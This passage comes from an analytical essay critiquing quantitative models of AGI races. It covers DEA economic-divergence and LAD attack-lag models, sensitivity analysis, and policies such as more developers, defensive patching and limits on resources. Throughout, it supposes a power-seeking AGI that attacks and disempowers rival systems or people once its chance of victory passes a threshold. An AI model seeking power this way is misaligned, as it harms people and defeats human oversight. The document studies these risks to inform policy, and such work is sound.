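The units also don't match. The calculation gives the number of log points that the technology gap gains each year, but the model multiplies λx by the gap. The two agree only when the gap is exactly 1, or a lead of about 2.7 to 1. When the gap is smaller, the model adds less each year than the estimate implies, and when it is larger, the model adds more. For example, if the gap starts at 0.25, an advantage that added a constant 0.5 a year would bring it to about 10 after 20 years. A λx of 0.5 would bring it to about 5,500 even without any help from deployment, which is physically meaningless as a gap in logarithms.

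Sytsma acknowledges that the equations are a linear approximation. If the follower caught up faster as the gap grew, fewer parameter values would lead to divergence, and a lead that would otherwise grow endlessly could remain finite, though very large. This could greatly change the share of runs that reach a 100-fold lead.

None of the published robustness checks changes the assumption that λx is more likely to be positive than negative. Using a 50-fold threshold raises the share of runs that end in a DEA by about one percentage point, and lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changes it by less than one. Widening the range for depreciation has no material effect. Moving the main parameters of the named scenarios up or down by 20 per cent almost never changes their outcomes. Sytsma also shows that a DEA remains possible if AI is an imperfect substitute for human labour.

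Sytsma chose wide ranges because AGI has no precedent, and narrow ones might have excluded an important possibility. Wide ranges are a sensible way to find out which mechanisms can produce a lasting lead, but giving every value in a range equal probability is still a judgement about how likely each one is. If the range for λx had ended at 0.10 instead of 0.50, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive. The overall share reaching 100-fold would then have been at most about 24 per cent, since smaller values of λx also produce slower growth.

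The parameters are also drawn independently, but they may be related. AI that can speed up its own development might also be easier to deploy, or a government might see its value and spend more on hardware. A forecast would need evidence about how likely each combination of parameter values is.

### From a richer bloc to a single winner

A bloc with an overwhelming economic lead could still contain several rivals, and it might split. Davidson considers 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or binding promises might prevent this among allies, and that a government could prevent it within one country. He considers a single company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds the possibility "strikingly plausible".

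Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance, because that depends on institutions, deterrence and people's choices. A bloc with 1 per cent of the leader's income might still have nuclear weapons, or AI systems with secure defences.

The DEA model also can't directly supply the lag for the LAD model. Suppose the technology gap is 0.5 and the follower's technology improves by 0.5 a year, so the follower needs one year to reach the leader's current level. If the gap later doubles to 1 but the follower now improves by 2 a year, it needs only six months. The leader's advantage has grown in the DEA model but halved in the LAD model. Kokotajlo's argument failed because of the same difference between a lead in ideas and a lead in time. To convert the gap into a lag, a modeller would need to know how fast the follower is improving, but the DEA model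 tracks only the difference between the blocs.

If an AGI can disable an undefended rival within weeks, the contest could end years before the income gap reaches 100-fold. Economic growth matters more if attacks take years to prepare, or if defences hold at first and the leader can use its growing wealth to overcome them later.

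## Testing how far the answer depends on the assumptions

Most of the inputs to these models, and some of their rules, are guesses. Sensitivity analysis means changing those guesses and recording how much the answer changes. The easiest test is to keep every best guess but widen the range of uncertainty around it.

### Widening the spread

In the example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein that gave 0.003, the average lag is 15 days and the leader typically attacks 12 days too late. The SD of the lag is only 3 days, so the modeller is 95 per cent sure that the lag is between about 9 and 21 days, which is more than anyone knows about a race that hasn't happened.

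If the SD of the lag is 15 days instead of 3, the SD of the leader's margin rises from 4.4 days to 15.3, and the probability becomes Φ(−12 / 15.3), or about 0.22. An exponential lag, which can't be negative, gives about 0.17 with the same mean. The two results are similar, and both are more than 50 times the probability in the published example.

The other example, with a lag of 60 days and a required head start of 3 days, is much less fragile. An exponential lag with a mean of 60 days lowers the probability from almost 1 to 0.95. Even so, a 5 per cent chance of failure could matter a lot to a leader that would suffer badly from a failed attack.

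### Changing one input at a time

Suppose the lag has an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 months, close to the typical lag between today's leading developers. The chance of a unipolar outcome is then e^(−w/4), where w is the required head start in months.

| Required head start | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.78 |
| 3 months | 0.47 |
| 12 months | 0.05 |

All three head starts are compatible with the evidence on attack and defence times, so a modeller can't work out from this evidence alone which outcome is more likely.

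*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) distinguishes a local analysis, which describes how a model behaves around one chosen point, from a global analysis, which covers the whole range that each input could take. Sytsma's 20 per cent changes to his named scenarios were a local check. In his intelligence explosion scenario, λx is 0.1, so the check only moves it between 0.08 and 0.12 and never reaches zero, the point at which a technological lead no longer produces a further lead.

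### Changing several inputs together

A modeller who thinks the three head starts are equally likely should average the three probabilities, which gives 0.43. This still assumes that a defence is quicker than an attack. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a defence takes at least as long as an attack, the leader needs no head start in half the cases and wins all of those. The probability is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.43, or 0.72.

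One yes-or-no question has therefore moved the model's answer from slightly below a half to well above it. To see how much this question matters compared with the other inputs, the modeller can use a variance-based analysis, often named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Variance is the average squared distance of the model's answer from its mean, and measures its uncertainty. The method divides this variance among the inputs.

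*Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) describes two measures for each input. The first-order index is the share of the variance in the model's output that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned that input's true value. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the modeller learned the true value of every other input. The two are equal if the input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs. A total index much larger than the first-order index means the input matters mostly in combination with others.

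The table applies both measures to the example, after adding uncertainty about the mean lag. The values of each input are equally likely.

| Input | Possible values | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a defence take at least as long as an attack? | Yes or no | 63% | 82% |
| Required head start, if a defence is quicker | 1, 3 or 12 months | 15% | 30% |
| Mean lag | 2, 4 or 8 months | 3% | 8% |

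The question about defence matters most. Learning the answer would remove 63 per cent of the variance, while learning the mean lag would remove 3 per cent. Researchers can measure the lag better than any other input, but more precise estimates of it would hardly help a modeller with these beliefs.

Changing one input at a time would have given a different ranking. If the starting values are a quicker defence, a head start of 3 months and a mean lag of 4 months, varying the head start moves the probability between 0.05 and 0.78, while switching to a slower defence raises it only from 0.47 to 1. If the starting values include a slower defence, changing the head start or the lag has no effect, so a modeller might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Lo Piano and colleagues call one-at-a-time testing perfunctory, but say it is still the most common kind.

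The ranking also depends on the modeller's beliefs. If the modeller puts the chance that a defence is the slower of the two at 10 per cent instead of 50, the required head start becomes the most important input, with a first-order index of 53 per cent. The index for the question about defence falls to 25 per cent.

The method that Lo Piano and colleagues describe for total indices needs N(k + 1) runs, where k is the number of inputs and N is the number of random samples. With three inputs and 10,000 samples, a model this small would need 40,000 runs, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. However, the standard version of the method requires independent inputs, and attack and defence times probably rise and fall together. If both are lognormal with equal spreads, the modeller can instead use their ratio and their geometric mean as inputs, which are independent however closely the original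 times are correlated.

The much wider ranges suggested earlier, with a median of 27 days for both attack and defence and about three months for the lag, give the leader about a 79 per cent chance of winning if all three are independent. The defence time has a fairly small effect. Even if every defence were ready the moment takeoff ended, the leader would still win about 70 per cent of the time, because the lag would usually be longer than the attack. With instant defences and attacks that typically took ten times as long, about nine months, the chance would fall to 31 per cent. With lags of this length, a modeller who expects a multipolar outcome has to believe that attacks are slow, because quick defences alone would still leave the leader likely to win.

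### Changing the rules

All of these tests assume that the outcome is unipolar exactly when AT is less than LT + DT. The next table starts from the example that gave 0.003 and changes one structural assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003 |
| Attack and defence times have a correlation of 0.8 | 0.0007 |
| The chance of success rises gradually with the leader's margin (k = 0.1 per day) | 0.24 |
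| Takeoff times differ by an unknown amount, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 15 days | 0.22 |
| The laggard's takeoff takes 15 days longer | 0.75 |

Correlation changes the conclusion least, because it only moves the probability further from a half. With the wide ranges, a correlation of 0.8 between the logarithms of the two times raises the probability from 0.79 to about 0.86.

The graded rule increases the 0.003 about eightyfold, because a leader that is 12 days late still has some chance of success. It also lowers the 0.87 in the earlier example to 0.62. Roussel and colleagues note that their graded formula becomes all-or-nothing as the uncertainty in it approaches zero. A modeller can therefore treat the strict rule as one end of a range and test several values along it, rather than choose between two rival models.

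If the leader's margin follows a bell curve, the graded rule can't change which outcome is likelier, because it treats equal margins on either side of zero symmetrically. With a skewed lag, however, the graded rule can change the likelier outcome. In the example with a mean lag of 4 months and a required head start of 3, the strict rule gives a 0.47 probability of a single winner, and a graded rule with k = 1 per month gives 0.51. Half of all lags in the exponential distribution are shorter than 2.8 months, but a few very long ones pull the average up to 4. The average margin is therefore positive even though the leader usually falls short. The change in probability is tiny, and it looks like a reversal only if the modeller reports just the likelier outcome.

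Unequal takeoff times matter more. If the laggard's takeoff is 15 days longer, the leader goes from being 12 days too late on average to 3 days early, which makes a very unlikely outcome likely. Longer confinement for safety testing could easily cause a difference of this size. If the modeller doesn't know which system will be slower, the effect is the same as being much less sure of the lag.

### Comparing policies

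A model can give an unreliable probability and still correctly predict whether a policy would raise or lower it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on this. They think more realistic versions of their model are unlikely to change the predicted effect of most of the measures they recommend.

Suppose an attack takes 4 months, a defence takes 1 month and the lag is exponential with a mean of 4 months. Such a lag could come from five independent developers who each need 16 months on average. The required head start is 3 months, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is 0.47. If the leader values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 40, it attacks when it thinks its chance of victory is above one third. Here it knows only the overall odds of 0.47, so it attacks.

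| Policy | Change in the example | New chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More developers | Nine instead of five | 0.22 |
| A head start for defence | Defence ready when takeoff ends | 0.37 |
| Limits on resources | Attacks and defences take 50 per cent longer | 0.32 |
| Costlier failed attacks | A failed attack is worth 0 instead of 40 | 0 |
| Uncertainty about position | Each system sees a 50 per cent chance that it is ahead | 0 |

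The sizes of these effects are a poor guide to which policy is best, because nobody knows how hard each change would be to make. It is more useful to know under what conditions each change stops working.

Increasing the number of developers from five to nine lowers the probability to 0.22 if the four new developers bring their own resources. If all nine share the resources of the original five, the average lead falls only to 3.6 months and the probability only to 0.43.

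**A head start for defence.** Patching weaknesses before takeoff ends, perhaps with AI tools that write the patches automatically, lowers the probability of a unipolar outcome only if it makes defence quicker than attack. If a defence took eight months, halving that time would leave the probability at 1. In the example, a defence already takes only a month, and even an instant one would leave the leader a 37 per cent chance. The policy never makes a unipolar outcome more likely, though, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that better patching would also make it harder for a hostile AI system to disempower people.

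**Limits on resources** are the least robust of the five measures. As before, the benefit disappears if the limits also stretch the lag by 50 per cent. It also depends on which formula is used for conflict. Halving both sides' computing power leaves the odds unchanged under the ratio formula but helps the laggard under the difference formula. With k set to 1 in the difference formula, going from 4 units against 2 to 2 against 1 lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 73 per cent.

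Limits can even backfire if only one side obeys them. If the laggard's defence takes 50 per cent longer but the leader's attack doesn't, the probability rises from 0.47 to 0.54. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar point about cheating on agreements enforced through mechanisms in AI chips. A state that breaks such an agreement first has about an even chance of winning the resulting race if its rival notices quickly, but possibly a much better one if it can build up a lead unseen. The case for limits on resources therefore depends on good enforcement.

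**Worse outcomes from failed attacks.** Making failure worth 0 raises the leader's threshold for attacking from one third to 0.6, so it no longer attacks. The change from 0.47 to 0 is abrupt because the example has only one leader with one set of beliefs. A modeller who was unsure of those beliefs would find a smaller fall. The policy has no effect on a leader that already knows whether it will win.

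Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest giving AGIs less information about their opponents' capabilities, which would help keep the leader unsure. Political scientists often find that better information prevents wars, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that it does so by helping the two sides reach a bargain, which the LAD model rules out. If AGIs can bargain, secrecy may do more harm than good.

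Another suggestion is to make victory less valuable, for example by designing AGIs to care much less about the distant future. If peace were worth 90 to the leader instead of 60, its threshold would be 0.83 and it would hold back without the threat of punishment. But a developer that could set an AGI's goals this precisely would already have solved a large part of the alignment problem.

**Uncertainty about position.** A system that has a 50 per cent chance of being ahead, and can't win from behind, estimates its chance of victory at about 0.24. This is below its threshold of one third for attacking, so it doesn't attack. Counting its own survival as evidence raises the estimate to 0.29 at most, which is still too low. But if a failed attack were worth 50 instead of 40, the system would attack.

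Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think changing what AGIs believe and value may be more feasible than changing the durations directly. The calculations suggest that these measures can also be more powerful, but they work only on a leader that is unsure of winning. If attacks are very quick or lags very long, the leader has little doubt about the outcome.

### Why more developers may not help

Adding developers makes a multipolar outcome more likely once a power-seeking AGI exists, but it also makes such an AGI harder to avoid, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept.

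An invented example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose that 90 per cent of unipolar outcomes and 35 per cent of multipolar ones end badly for people, and that there is a 40 per cent chance that anyone builds a power-seeking AGI. With five developers, the chance of a bad ending is

0.4 × (0.47 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.35) ≈ 0.24.

With nine developers instead of five, the figure in brackets, which is the chance of a bad ending if somebody builds such a system, falls from 0.61 to 0.47. This large improvement is cancelled out if the four extra projects raise the chance that somebody builds the system from 40 per cent to 52. If they raise it further, a bad ending is more likely with nine developers than with five.

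Two other works give reasons to take this seriously. Roussel and colleagues expect that with more states in the race, a moratorium on superintelligence would be in every state's interest under a narrower range of conditions, although they have not modelled this. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it. More actors then have a reason to acquire it, which makes any system of controls harder to maintain. If he is right, the number of developers may grow without any policy to encourage it, and a government that adds more developers would make its own controls harder to enforce.

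### Probabilities stated without a model

Some forecasters state their probabilities directly, without building a model. One forecast posted online gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project will attempt a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance that it will attempt a multipolar one. It puts the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe (human extinction or disempowerment) at one quarter if the project attempts a unipolar outcome and three quarters if it attempts a multipolar one.

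| Attempted outcome | Chance of the attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | About 17% |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The remaining 58 per cent is the probability of catastrophe. Somebody could correctly quote this forecast as giving a 67 per cent chance of a unipolar attempt, a 17 per cent chance of a unipolar outcome, or a 40 per cent chance of a unipolar outcome if there is no catastrophe. None of these figures is comparable with a LAD probability, because the competitors in the forecast are nations and an AI system that defeated everyone would count as a catastrophe. The LAD model would count the same event as a unipolar outcome.

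The forecast's arithmetic also treats every unipolar attempt that avoids catastrophe as a success. But a nation could try to dominate and fail, leaving several powers in place. If half of the attempts that avoid catastrophe ended that way, the probability of a unipolar outcome would fall to 8 per cent and that of a multipolar outcome would rise to 33 per cent. The LAD model was designed to determine whether an attempt succeeds, so a model like it could supply the missing step if its competitors were nations, as they are in the forecast.

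Direct judgement can take account of things that a small model leaves out, such as secret projects, treaties and a leader that chooses to give up its power. However, readers cannot tell how much weight each of these received.

*Fragmented Superintelligence (FSI)* (2026), a framework self-published in an open repository, gives a 55 to 65 per cent probability that several superintelligent systems will coexist in lasting strategic competition. The framework has four scenarios, so the remaining 35 to 45 per cent is not the probability of a single winner. The range is surprisingly narrow, given that changing the required head start in the LAD model from one month to three moves that model's probability by 31 percentage points.

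### A checklist for published probabilities

1. Who are the competitors, and what would one of them have to do to count as the only winner?
2. What period does the probability cover, and what does it take for granted, such as the existence of a power-seeking AGI?
3. Is the number a degree of belief, a lower bound, a share of simulated runs or the chance of an attempt?
4. Where did each range come from, and does any range make one outcome likely before the model runs?
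5. How much does the answer move if the least certain input has a much wider spread?
6. Did the modeller vary the inputs together, and allow for those that are likely to rise and fall together?
7. Which single change to the rules would make the other outcome likelier, and how plausible is it?
8. If the work recommends a policy, does the policy still help when the leader is well informed, when only one side complies, and when the policy affects whether anyone builds the system at all?
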